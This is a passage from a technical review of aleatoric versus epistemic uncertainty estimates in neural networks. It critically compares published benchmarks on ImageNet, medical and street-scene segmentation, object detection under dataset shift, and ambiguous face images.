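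Mucsányi and colleagues note that ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so some correlation is inevitable. To measure how much, they replaced the model's aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the human labels and correlated that with the model's epistemic estimate from the Bregman decomposition. The highest value for any method was 0.45, well below 0.78, and they concluded that the decomposition formulas caused the rest.

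The Bregman decomposition provides a second comparison because it has a separate term for model bias. This bias is the distance between the human label probabilities and the model's central prediction, a kind of average over the ensemble. The table gives the rank correlations for all three comparisons.

| Quantities compared | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate and epistemic estimate | 0.78 to 0.99 | At least 0.93 for 11 of 12 methods |
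| Human label entropy and epistemic estimate | At most 0.45 | At most 0.39 |
| Human label entropy and model bias | 0.45 to 0.52 | Above 0.59 |

The true correlation could be higher than 0.45. That figure relies on the model's own epistemic estimate, and it will be too low if the estimate is a poor measure of what the model doesn't know. Human label entropy is also imprecise, because it comes from a limited number of annotators. If each of the two measurements correlated at 0.76 with its target, a true correlation of 0.78 would produce an observed one of 0.45. An epistemic estimate that responds to ambiguity would cause the opposite error and make the inevitable part look too large.

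The human-label task gives another reason for caution, because even the estimates that Mucsányi and colleagues selected for it reached only about 0.46. A correlation of 0.45 between label entropy and an epistemic estimate is therefore close to the best that any method achieved with those labels. It is not directly comparable with 0.78, which is the correlation between two outputs of the same model, neither of which contains annotation error.

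The bias figures do not depend on the spread of the model's predictions, and they suggest a somewhat larger overlap between ambiguous images and images that the model gets wrong for avoidable reasons. But the same human labels are used to measure both ambiguity and bias, so mistakes in the labels could inflate the correlation.

The 0.45 estimate therefore weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. For methods with correlations near 0.78, a large part of the correlation could be legitimate. This is hard to believe for methods near 0.99, because ranking thousands of photographs by ambiguity would have to give almost the same order as ranking them by rarity, and a photograph can be clear and rare, or ambiguous and common, such as one of a desk with a screen and a keyboard.

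### The pretrained networks

The ImageNet networks in the benchmark all started from the same pretrained weights, like the fine-tuned ensemble of de Jong and colleagues, so their correlations may be higher than those of independently trained networks. Their epistemic estimates may also be poorer, in which case 0.45 would underestimate the inevitable part.

Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, however. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and most of their correlations were at least 0.93.

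The methods ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.5 or less between the two rankings on nine of thirteen measures. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that results on small datasets are a poor guide to results on large ones, while de Jong and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from pretraining. The benchmark changed both the dataset and the starting weights, so it cannot separate these explanations.

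De Jong and colleagues also ran their own ImageNet experiment, in which the average epistemic estimate hardly changed with label noise. This result is compatible with the benchmark's, though they present it as a correction. An estimate can keep the same average across noise levels while still ranking ambiguous images above clear ones.

The benchmark also includes a test that avoids the objection about hard and rare images. Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and tested them all on the same images. The ambiguity of those images could not change, but the deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.103 and then to 0.084 as the training set grew. This is a total fall of 64%, compared with 77% for the epistemic estimate (0.161 to 0.037). Dropout showed a similar pattern.

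This is better evidence of entanglement than any correlation within a single dataset, because only the amount of training data changed. The aleatoric estimate fell with more data here, whereas it rose in de Jong and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment. In both cases, the estimate changed with the amount of training data, which should not affect it.

### A distance score paired with ordinary probabilities

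Mucsányi and colleagues also looked for a better pair of estimates among their nineteen methods. They suggest taking the aleatoric estimate from the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier, and the epistemic one from the *Mahalanobis method*, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. It works in four steps:

1. Pass the training images through the finished network and record the features at several layers. At each layer, calculate the average features for each class (μ) and one covariance matrix for all classes (Σ), which describes how much the features usually vary around those averages.
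2. For a new image with features f, calculate its squared distance from each class average, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and keep the smallest. Dividing by the usual variation means that an unusual value counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. With two unrelated features whose variances are 4 and 1, a shift of 4 units gives a squared distance of 4 in the first and 16 in the second.
3. Change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that brings the image closer to that class, then calculate the distance again. This is meant to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.
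4. Combine the distances from all the layers into one score. A simple classifier learns how much weight each layer should get, using a separate set of images of which half are normal and half are out-of-distribution.

The Mahalanobis score detected corruption of severity two better than any other method, and it had no correlation with human label entropy. Its rank correlation with the ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues think this is mainly because the Mahalanobis score comes from the network's internal features, while the classifier's uncertainty comes from its final output.

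The main weakness is the fourth step. The method learned its weights from images with the same level of corruption as the test images, and no other method had this advantage. Deep and shallow ensembles still overtook it at severity three. At severities four and five, it did worse than the ordinary classifier, even though stronger corruption should be easier to detect. A car maker could tune such a score for light fog, but these results give little reason to expect it to perform best in dense fog, let alone for an unfamiliar vehicle.

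Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), another method in the benchmark, also compares an image's features with those of the training set, but it never trains on corrupted examples. It had the lowest AUROC on the corruption task, at 0.675, which suggests that distance alone is not enough. DDU differs in other ways too, such as using only one layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

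The Mahalanobis method is also slow, because its third step calculates how each pixel affects the distance. On ImageNet, it took 1.54 seconds per batch, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary classifier and 0.48 for the deep ensemble.

Mucsányi and colleagues use the low correlation of 0.15 as further evidence that the two estimates need not be correlated on ImageNet. But this holds only if the Mahalanobis score measures epistemic uncertainty on normal images as well as corrupted ones, and there is reason to doubt that. They say networks have more epistemic uncertainty about ambiguous ImageNet photographs because there are fewer of them. A good epistemic estimate should therefore correlate somewhat with human label entropy, but the Mahalanobis score does not. It may detect mild corruption well but miss much of what the network has failed to learn about ordinary photographs.

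## Studies of image segmentation

A segmentation network produces an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate for every pixel, so researchers can check where in an image each estimate is high as well as which images it ranks highest. In some medical datasets, several doctors have outlined the same object. Researchers treat the pixels where the outlines differ as ambiguous, so the aleatoric estimate should be high there. To test whether the epistemic estimate detects unfamiliar images, researchers usually must combine thousands of pixel values into one score per image, and the method they choose can change the result.

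### Spheres, lung nodules and street scenes

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, tested the split on three kinds of data, each with a source of ambiguity and a shift:

- **Simulated objects.** The training images were three-dimensional and showed a sphere. To create ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues blurred its border and generated three outlines, the smallest a tenth the size of the largest. To create a shift, they changed the object's brightness, shape or position.
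- **Lung scans.** They used 901 nodules from CT scans, each outlined by four radiologists. In one shift, the networks trained on solid or partly solid nodules and met non-solid ones. In the other, they trained on benign nodules and met malignant ones.
- **Street scenes.** The networks trained on images from the video game GTA V and met real photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. To create ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues relabelled five classes at random, turning "car" into an invented class "car 2" with a probability of one third, for example.

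Kahl and colleagues compared an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks and two other methods. *Test-time augmentation* runs one network on flipped and noisy copies of an image and compares the outputs. A *stochastic segmentation network* learns to produce several different outlines for the same image. Because those outlines mimic disagreement between annotators, they used the outlines' mutual information as the aleatoric estimate and the remaining entropy as the epistemic one, which reverses the usual roles of the two measures.

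The table gives the ensemble's results. The first two numeric columns show correlations, across pixels, between each estimate and the variance of the annotators' labels. The last two show AUROCs for telling shifted images from familiar ones. Each image is scored by its most uncertain small patch.

| Data | Disagreement: aleatoric | Disagreement: epistemic | Shift: aleatoric | Shift: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
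| Simulated objects | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Lung, non-solid nodules | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung, malignant nodules | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

On the simulated objects, each estimate performed much better at its intended task than at the other's, but this result depended on the test's design. The shift figures in that row come from a test with blurred familiar objects and sharp unfamiliar ones, so an estimate that rises with blur wrongly ranks many familiar objects as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. When neither group was blurred, the aleatoric estimate detected the shift about as well as the epistemic one (0.94 and 0.95).

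The separation was weaker on the lung scans. The radiologists disagreed mostly about the borders of nodules, and separately trained networks probably also draw slightly different edges there, which would make both estimates high at the same pixels. For the stochastic segmentation network, the supposedly epistemic estimate even matched the radiologists' disagreement slightly better than the aleatoric one did. For the networks trained on solid nodules, the figures were 0.64 for the epistemic estimate and 0.59 for the aleatoric one.

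On the street scenes, the two estimates were clearly separated with some methods but not all. The epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.93 with test-time augmentation, which needed only four copies of each image, but 0.46 with Monte Carlo dropout, slightly worse than chance. The networks in this test had been pretrained on ImageNet, so sharing pretrained weights does not always ruin an ensemble's epistemic estimate, although it seemed to in de Jong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

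Kahl and colleagues also tested the estimates on practical tasks, and the best estimate was not always the one that theory recommends. For finding failed segmentations, the epistemic estimate was better than total uncertainty on the lung scans, and the aleatoric estimate was better on the street scenes. In theory, total uncertainty should be best at this task because segmentations can fail from either noise or a lack of knowledge. They concluded that nobody should assume either that a method separates the two uncertainties or that separating them helps.

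### Why random label flips are too easy

The good result on street scenes partly depends on artificial ambiguity. Christensen and colleagues object that random label flipping is a poor simulation because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce it. The rule would split each car pixel's "car" probability in an ordinary segmentation, giving two thirds to "car" and one third to "car 2". Every car would then have the same 0.92 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, whether in full view or half hidden by a van. Flipping therefore tests whether a network has learned how often a label changes, but not whether it can recognise an ambiguous object.

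Most methods did poorly even on this easy version. Kahl and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the methods' emphasis on object borders. If a network is also unsure whether a pixel belongs to a car or the road, and both classes can be flipped, the entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.92 bits. The random flips don't move the borders, so the annotations contain no disagreement to match this added uncertainty. The stochastic segmentation network, which can change the label of a whole region at once, reached a correlation of 0.70.

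The objection weakens the shift result less, because the change from game images to photographs is real. However, Kahl and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate's advantage grew when the familiar images contained more ambiguity, so the flips may have increased its advantage here too.

### How a large object passes for a shift

The AUROC of 0.29 for the aleatoric estimate on street scenes is less reassuring than it looks. An estimate that ignored the shift would score 0.5, whereas this one usually ranked the familiar game images as more uncertain than the real photographs. When Kahl and colleagues summed the same pixel values over the whole image instead of taking the most uncertain patch, the AUROC rose to 0.67. Depending on the aggregation method, then, the aleatoric estimate either fell or rose under the same shift. (Kendall and Gal, who averaged over all pixels, also found a rise.)

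Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, describe a pattern that may explain this. In their version of the test, uncertainty in the game images was high but concentrated in places such as the front of the player's car, while in the photographs it was more spread out. Scoring each image by its most uncertain patch would give higher scores to the game images, while summing the uncertainty would give higher scores to the photographs.

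Object size causes another problem. Suppose a network segments a square nodule in an image of 100 × 100 pixels. It assigns 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum, to each pixel that touches the outside of the nodule's edge, and none to the others. The table compares a small and a large familiar nodule with a small unfamiliar one that has twice as much uncertainty around its edge.

| Nodule | Total bits | Mean per image pixel | Total ÷ border length | Total ÷ nodule area |
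|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10 pixels wide | 40 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Familiar, 30 pixels wide | 120 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Unfamiliar, 10 pixels wide | 80 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.80 |

The large familiar nodule ranks as the most unusual by the mean, although the network's uncertainty is no higher at any part of its border than it is for the small familiar nodule. Dividing by border length removes the effect of size, but dividing by area overcorrects, so a small familiar nodule scores three times as high as a large familiar one.

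Border length is the right divisor only when the uncertainty lies along the border. If the network were instead uncertain about every pixel inside the two familiar nodules, dividing by border length would give 2.5 and 7.5, and size would again determine the ranking.

This matters for the malignant nodules in the lung scans, which tend to be larger than benign ones. When Kahl and colleagues scored each image by its most uncertain patch, the ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both detected the shift to malignant nodules with an AUROC of 0.89. When they averaged only the pixels above a threshold, the AUROC fell to 0.53 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.75 for the epistemic one. Some of the apparent success may therefore have come from detecting large nodules. Guarino and colleagues also found that the plain average worked very well on malignant nodules, and gave the nodules' size as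 one reason. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes a related bias of mean confidence towards images with large objects.

Averaging uncertainty across all pixels was close to guessing in six of the ten shift tests that Guarino and colleagues ran. One reason is that a plain average ignores how the uncertainty is arranged. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an uncertainty of 0.01 bits at every pixel has the same average as 1 bit at each of 100 pixels and none elsewhere, though the second pattern could come from an unrecognised pedestrian. Averaging within each predicted class and then combining the class averages worked better overall, as did a statistical model that learned which combinations of several scores were normal for familiar images. No method was best on every dataset.

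### Nineteen combinations of models

Kahl and colleagues tested models of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Christensen and colleagues combined the two kinds to see whether changing one part of the combined model affects only the estimate that part is meant to supply.

The study used four aleatoric models. The simplest was an ordinary segmentation network, called *softmax* in the study after the function that produces its class probabilities. The other three can draw several outlines for one image: a stochastic segmentation network, a probabilistic U-Net and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an outline step by step.

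For epistemic uncertainty, they used an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, two versions of *SWAG*, and no epistemic model. SWAG saves a network's weights repeatedly near the end of training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them. The simpler version ignores correlations between weights. An ordinary network without an epistemic model always gives the same output for a given image, so it has no spread to measure. Leaving out that combination reduces the 20 possible combinations to 19.

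Christensen and colleagues averaged up to ten sampled outlines for each set of weights into class probabilities, then applied the entropy decomposition across the sets. All the networks had a similar design and about 16 million parameters, and they repeated each experiment five times.

The three datasets were:

- 15,096 slices of lung scans, each with outlines from four radiologists
- 2,260 slices of MRI scans of throat tumours, also with outlines from four radiologists
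- 1,345 photographs of the retina, in which five eye doctors outlined two parts of the optic nerve head

To create the shifts, the team added blur, noise or contrast changes to the lung images and typical scanner faults to the MRI images. For the retina, they trained on photographs from one camera and tested on those from two others. None of these shifts relied on larger objects, and the team divided the uncertainty by border length when detecting them. If a network outlined no object, they divided by 1. In the example above, a missed nodule with 40 bits of surrounding uncertainty would score 40 instead of 1, so it could still be mistaken for a shift.

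Kahl and colleagues kept only lung nodules that all four radiologists had outlined. But in Christensen and colleagues' slices, up to three of the four outlines can be empty, and most of the disagreement is about whether there is a nodule at all. Researchers can therefore use the same collection of scans to test two different kinds of ambiguity.

### A proxy for entanglement

Theory recommends a different estimate for each of the three tasks in the study. The epistemic estimate should be best at detecting shifts and the aleatoric estimate at matching disagreement between annotators. Total uncertainty should be best for calibration. Christensen and colleagues compare the recommended estimate with one that theory does not recommend, using the formula

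Δ = s × (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

U_c is the recommended estimate's score on the task, and U_i is the other estimate's score. The sign s is 1 when a higher score is better and −1 when a lower one is better, as with calibration error. Equal scores give Δ = 0. If the epistemic estimate detects a shift with an AUROC of 0.8 and the aleatoric one with 0.6, Δ is 0.18. If the total uncertainty has a calibration error of 0.02 and the other estimate has 0.04, Δ is 0.41.

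A larger Δ is meant to indicate better separation. The formula and the rest of the analysis make this clear, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states that a win for the recommended estimate suggests coupling.

Christensen and colleagues warn that Δ does not directly measure dependence between the two estimates, and that its absolute values should be interpreted with caution. A positive value shows only that the recommended estimate scored higher than the other. If the epistemic estimate has an AUROC of 0.95 and the aleatoric estimate 0.90, Δ is 0.03, even though the aleatoric estimate also clearly responds to the shift. De Jong and colleagues' orthogonality is stricter because it requires each estimate to be unaffected by the other source of uncertainty.

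The scale of Δ also differs between tasks. When both AUROCs are at least 0.5, Δ cannot exceed 0.41. The formula fails when a correlation is negative. For the ensemble on Kahl and colleagues' street scenes, the correlations of 0.27 and −0.23 would give a Δ of about −2.1, although the aleatoric estimate was clearly better. That value is far outside the intended range of −1 to 1.

### The recommended estimate usually won

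The recommended estimate did better for most models and tasks. Ensembles gave the best overall results in both performance and Δ. The table shows average ranks over the three tasks, where 1 is the best of the 19 combinations and 10 is the middle. Each cell gives the rank for performance, then the rank for Δ.

| Combination | Lung | Throat | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble | 4.8 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
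| Stochastic segmentation network, ensemble | 7.9 / 10.3 | 2.8 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble | 8.4 / 9.1 | 12.6 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 6.2 |
| Diffusion model, ensemble | 3.7 / 6.5 | 7.8 / 7.7 | 9.8 / 7.5 |
| Softmax, dropout | 10.5 / 9.9 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 5.4 / 10.2 |

The ensemble of ordinary softmax networks had the best average rank for Δ on every dataset, though its lead was sometimes tiny compared with the variation between runs. It also performed best on the throat and retina images. Ranks do not show the size of a difference, so they are stronger evidence for choosing an ensemble over dropout than for any claim about how well the ensemble separates the two uncertainties. The two rankings need to be read together because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. On the throat images, for example, the probabilistic U-Net ensemble ranked fairly well for Δ but performed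 worse than most combinations.

If the two uncertainties were fully separate, the choice of aleatoric model would not affect shift detection. This was roughly true for ensembles, whose results formed a group apart from the others. The results for dropout and SWAG still clustered by aleatoric model, especially on the lung scans, so changing the aleatoric model in a dropout or SWAG system could also change how well it detects unfamiliar images. The aleatoric model also largely determined calibration, which should have depended on the epistemic model as well.

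Christensen and colleagues also criticise Kahl and colleagues for reversing the roles of the stochastic segmentation network's two uncertainty estimates. Models with no epistemic part usually performed worse, and neither the usual nor the reversed roles clearly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that the decomposition has no sound basis for such models, because all the spread comes from a component trained to reproduce ambiguity.

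### Epistemic estimates below a fifth of the aleatoric ones

Christensen and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two estimates. On the shifted images, where the model's lack of knowledge should have mattered most, the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one for every combination with an epistemic model. They interpret this as epistemic collapse. The effect was stronger for dropout and the simpler version of SWAG than for full SWAG and ensembles.

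Unlike ensembles, dropout and SWAG derive all their predictions from one training run. If those predictions are too similar, uncertainty that should appear as disagreement between them may end up in the aleatoric estimate. Researchers suggest that this similarity causes some of the entanglement between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates and keeps total uncertainty from improving calibration much.

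However, the softmax ensemble was the best combination overall, even though collapse was worse for softmax models than for models that draw several outlines. Small epistemic values can still rank images correctly. The team also tried enlarging the epistemic estimate, for example by multiplying it by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric one, but this did not help, so the small values cannot be the whole problem.

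The measurements also don't show that larger networks caused the collapse, because the networks were all about the same size. The number of classes may have contributed. The lung and throat images have only two classes, which limits total uncertainty to 1 bit and so keeps the epistemic estimate small at unclear borders.

### From medical scans to road scenes

The advantage of ensembles over dropout seems to hold for road scenes too. In Kahl and colleagues' test with game images and photographs, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of about 0.9 with the ensemble and about 0.5 with dropout, however they aggregated the pixels. But test-time augmentation, which used a single network, did at least as well as the ensemble in that test. Christensen and colleagues did not include test-time augmentation.

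There is less reason to expect the ratio of 0.2 to hold for Cityscapes. Its 19 standard classes raise the maximum uncertainty to 4.25 bits. The medical images were also cropped around one region of interest, while a street scene contains many objects of very different sizes. A nearby lorry could raise the average uncertainty much as a large nodule does, but the correct divisor is less obvious when the border of every car, kerb and tree adds to the uncertainty.

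Published uncertainty figures may not refer to the same quantity. *Hyper-V2X* (2026) covers vehicles that combine their sensor data into a map seen from above. Its aleatoric estimate is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which normally measures total uncertainty, so the estimate includes any disagreement between the repeated predictions.

Results can also change from one road dataset to another. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared 39 ways of producing predictions on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated driving images, using three base networks. They measured how much repeated predictions improved on a single pass of the same network, not how well the methods separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. No combination of dataset and base network gave a reliable improvement across tasks. Repeated predictions often improved the detection of unfamiliar objects by more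 than 10%. But when the networks also had to tell individual objects apart, such as two adjacent cars, repeated predictions could be worse than a single pass at finding failed segmentations, and in some cases made calibration much worse. Smith and Ferrie therefore doubt that any uncertainty method will generalise to real conditions unless engineers test it on the dataset and network they plan to use.

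## Tests of detectors and classifiers under dataset shift

An ensemble's epistemic estimate can detect dataset shift only if the members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Training makes them agree on familiar inputs because they all fit the same labels. The loss normally includes no unfamiliar inputs, so the members disagree on them only if they happen to extrapolate differently.

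### When members disagree away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a thought experiment to show that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee epistemic uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, g and h, which give different answers for every input. Once the training data rule out h, the model has no epistemic uncertainty left, even about unfamiliar inputs. Its confidence is justified only if g also holds for those inputs, but the epistemic estimate is zero whether or not it does.

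Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so plenty of disagreement might survive. D'Angelo and Henning examined this for infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to *Gaussian processes* and allow exact inference in regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs depend on each other.

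With one common kernel, the RBF kernel, the dependence fades with distance and the epistemic variance behaves as the usual reading expects. For a single noise-free training point at 0, with a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at x is

1 − exp(−x²)

This is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data.

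Networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of unit, have a different kernel. Their prior variance changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between the kernel and distance. For an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, the most uncertain test digit had a much higher epistemic estimate than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the two ranges overlap, but not by how much. The inference was exact, so better approximations of the posterior would not remove the overlap.

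A good prior can make the epistemic estimate worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On data from a repeating curve, a periodic kernel had a lower average test error than the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029, with wide variation between runs), but its uncertainty also stayed low far from the training data. A low epistemic estimate on a distant input can be correct, because a curve known to repeat can be predicted far from the observed points.

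### Unfamiliar but easy, familiar but hard

An ordinary car on a street in a new city can be easy for a network to recognize, while an image of a wheelchair user from the same source as the training data can be hard because few training images show one. An accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be low for the car and high for the wheelchair user, so it would score badly on a test of whether it detects the new city.

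In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument. They distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether an input comes from the training distribution. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog, because its training never required features that distinguish aeroplanes from both.

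In experiments on ImageNet classifiers, scores based on the class outputs were poor at separating out-of-distribution images, a source of epistemic uncertainty, from familiar photographs with several valid labels, a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Their AUROC was only about 0.6. In a comparison of 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution ones.

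Those scores do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone might ignore the ambiguity of photographs with several labels, but Li and colleagues argue that it still cannot measure how unfamiliar an input is. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

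One experiment used a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As training data was added, the posterior narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until its performance fell towards that of a single network.

The argument also assumes that enough familiar data would rule out every alternative function. If two settings of the weights give the same predictions on all familiar images but different predictions on unfamiliar ones, no amount of familiar data can remove their disagreement. Such pairs are less likely in the experiment, where only one linear layer could vary, than in a deep ensemble. Li and colleagues' maps also show the highest class probability of the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part.

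Kendall and Gal's results only partly fit the argument, because extra outdoor training images lowered epistemic variance on indoor images for depth but not for segmentation.

Detecting shift may also be the wrong goal. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a network to recognise objects correctly under a mild shift rather than flag the shift. A detector that is still accurate in its first snowfall does not need to flag the snow. The two goals can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a varied set of outside images, its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A test of shift detection should therefore also report accuracy, since a low epistemic estimate is a fault only if the predictions have become worse.

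### Fog, blur and noise belong to both categories

Researchers often create a shift by corrupting familiar images, because they can control the severity and already have the labels. But D'Angelo and Henning give a blurry image as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, while Li and colleagues class common noise corruptions as a kind of dataset shift. Both descriptions can be true of the same image, because a blurred photo of a street differs from the sharp ones in the training data and also contains less information about what is there.

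Information theory makes the second effect precise. Let X be a clear image, Y its label and X′ a corrupted copy made without looking at the label. Then

H(Y | X′) ≥ H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the label that remains for someone who knows X. Corruption can leave the true aleatoric uncertainty unchanged or raise it, but on average it cannot lower it.

Some corruptions remove more information from an image than others. Halving every pixel value is reversible apart from rounding, so a darkened image is unfamiliar but still contains nearly all the original information. Pixelation replaces neighbouring pixels with their average, so two pixels with values of 10 and 30 become indistinguishable from two pixels with values of 20. Covering part of an image removes all the information in that part.

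Training a second network on many corrupted images can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a network trained in clear weather has an average loss of 0.8 bits on foggy images, and a second network, trained on so many foggy images that more would not help, has a loss of 0.3 bits. More training data could remove 0.5 bits of the first network's loss, so that part is epistemic. The remaining 0.3 bits are aleatoric if the second network uses all the relevant information in the image. Otherwise, 0.3 bits is an upper limit on the aleatoric part.

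Without such a comparison, a corruption test like the one Mucsányi and colleagues ran on ImageNet cannot cleanly show entanglement. It can still show whether the epistemic estimate responds to a shift, and whether strongly enough to be useful.

### Detectors on sketches and tattoos

Müller and colleagues ran such a test on three object detectors in April 2026. They fine-tuned them on COCO and tested them on COCO-O, which contains the same categories of object in bad weather and as paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table gives their results with Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy is mean average precision, the standard detection score, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

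| Detector | Accuracy: COCO | Accuracy: weather | Accuracy: tattoo | Entropy: COCO | Entropy: weather | Entropy: tattoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.101 | 1.569 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.156 | 0.00920 | 0.01005 | 0.01121 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.0942 | 0.1247 |

On the tattoo images, accuracy fell by 76% for Faster R-CNN and by about 69% for YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx. Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled, which Müller and colleagues interpret as a "robust ability to express epistemic uncertainty". Entropy changed little in absolute terms for the other two detectors, which the researchers take as a sign of overconfidence.

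But this entropy measures total uncertainty, so calling the rise epistemic assumes what a decomposition is meant to test. A tattoo of a bear may lack the colour and texture that distinguish a bear from a dog, so some of the rise could be aleatoric. Müller and colleagues could have checked this without running the detectors again, by subtracting the average entropy of the single passes from the total.

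Comparing entropies between detectors is also problematic because they are on different scales. Faster R-CNN's is the entropy of one set of class probabilities, while the other two detectors' is the much smaller average over 80 yes-or-no scores. Relative changes are somewhat fairer to compare. Entropy rises by 97% for Faster R-CNN, 22% for YOLOv8x and 33% for RT-DETRx. The last two rises are still small for detectors that have lost more than two thirds of their accuracy, but not negligible.

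Discarding low-confidence boxes can also hide a failure. On a difficult image, a detector may miss most objects and keep only high-confidence boxes. The missed objects aren't included in the average entropy, so the average can stay low even when the detector fails.

On the weather images, which matter most for driving, entropy gave the weakest warning for RT-DETRx, whose accuracy fell by 12% while its entropy rose by less than 1%. Lower accuracy can also come with lower entropy. Faster R-CNN was less accurate on sketches than on handmade objects (0.059 against 0.102), but its entropy was also lower on sketches (1.310 against 1.505), so an engineer relying on entropy would wrongly judge the handmade objects to be the more dangerous condition.

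### Ambiguous faces and corrupted faces

In June 2026, Inoshita and Ueno computed both estimates in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. They used FER+, a set of face photographs in which ten people labelled each face with an emotion. They fine-tuned five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and applied the entropy decomposition. The table gives each estimate's AUROC for detecting faces that the annotators disagreed about and for detecting corrupted faces.

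| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces with high label disagreement | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Finding corrupted faces | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Each estimate was better at its own task, but the epistemic estimate led by only 0.012 on corrupted faces. Both estimates rose under corruption, and Inoshita and Ueno accept that the two are not fully separate. They claim a weaker "conditional separation", in which each estimate is more closely related to its own target. Such a small lead is weak evidence for that claim under dataset shift.

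The epistemic estimate did better under strong corruption. At the highest severity, its average AUROC over five types of corruption was 0.699, compared with 0.663 for plain confidence (the highest class probability of a single network). The advantage was largest for pixelation (0.111) and random noise (0.077), smaller for blur (0.034) and almost absent for changes in brightness (0.002). When a patch covered the centre of the face, the epistemic estimate scored 0.042 lower than plain confidence.

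Loss of information might explain the result for covered faces. If all five networks give similarly uncertain predictions for a hidden expression, their mutual information stays low, while plain confidence falls because it responds to both kinds of uncertainty. But pixelation also destroys information, and the epistemic estimate had its largest advantage there. The brightness result is also hard to explain, because a reversible change loses no information and should be the purest case of shift. Perhaps the networks had already learned to handle different lighting, in which case a low epistemic estimate would be correct.

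Inoshita and Ueno built their system to reject corrupted faces and to keep ambiguous ones, reporting them as ambiguous. With a threshold that rejected 70% of the corrupted faces, the epistemic estimate kept 18.0% of the ambiguous familiar faces and plain confidence kept 9.8%, which they present as an improvement of about 1.8 times. However, rejecting 70% of all images at random would keep 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic threshold rejected a larger share of the ambiguous faces (82%) than of the corrupted ones (70%).

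The summary scores for this trade-off confirm the problem. The epistemic estimate scored 0.424 and plain confidence 0.376, both below the 0.5 that random rejection would score. A small classifier trained on seven uncertainty features scored only 0.476 on types of corruption missing from its training. Separate uncertainty estimates worked better than a single one for this task, but the epistemic estimate was still higher for ambiguous faces than for most of the corrupted ones.

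The epistemic estimate was better at detecting images without a face, with an AUROC of 0.754, though the test had only 176 such images. It barely distinguished FER+ from RAF-DB, a second collection of faces, with an AUROC of 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno call this desirable because they consider the change to RAF-DB harmless. As evidence, they found that the statistical distance between the two collections was less than half the distance that strong noise produces.

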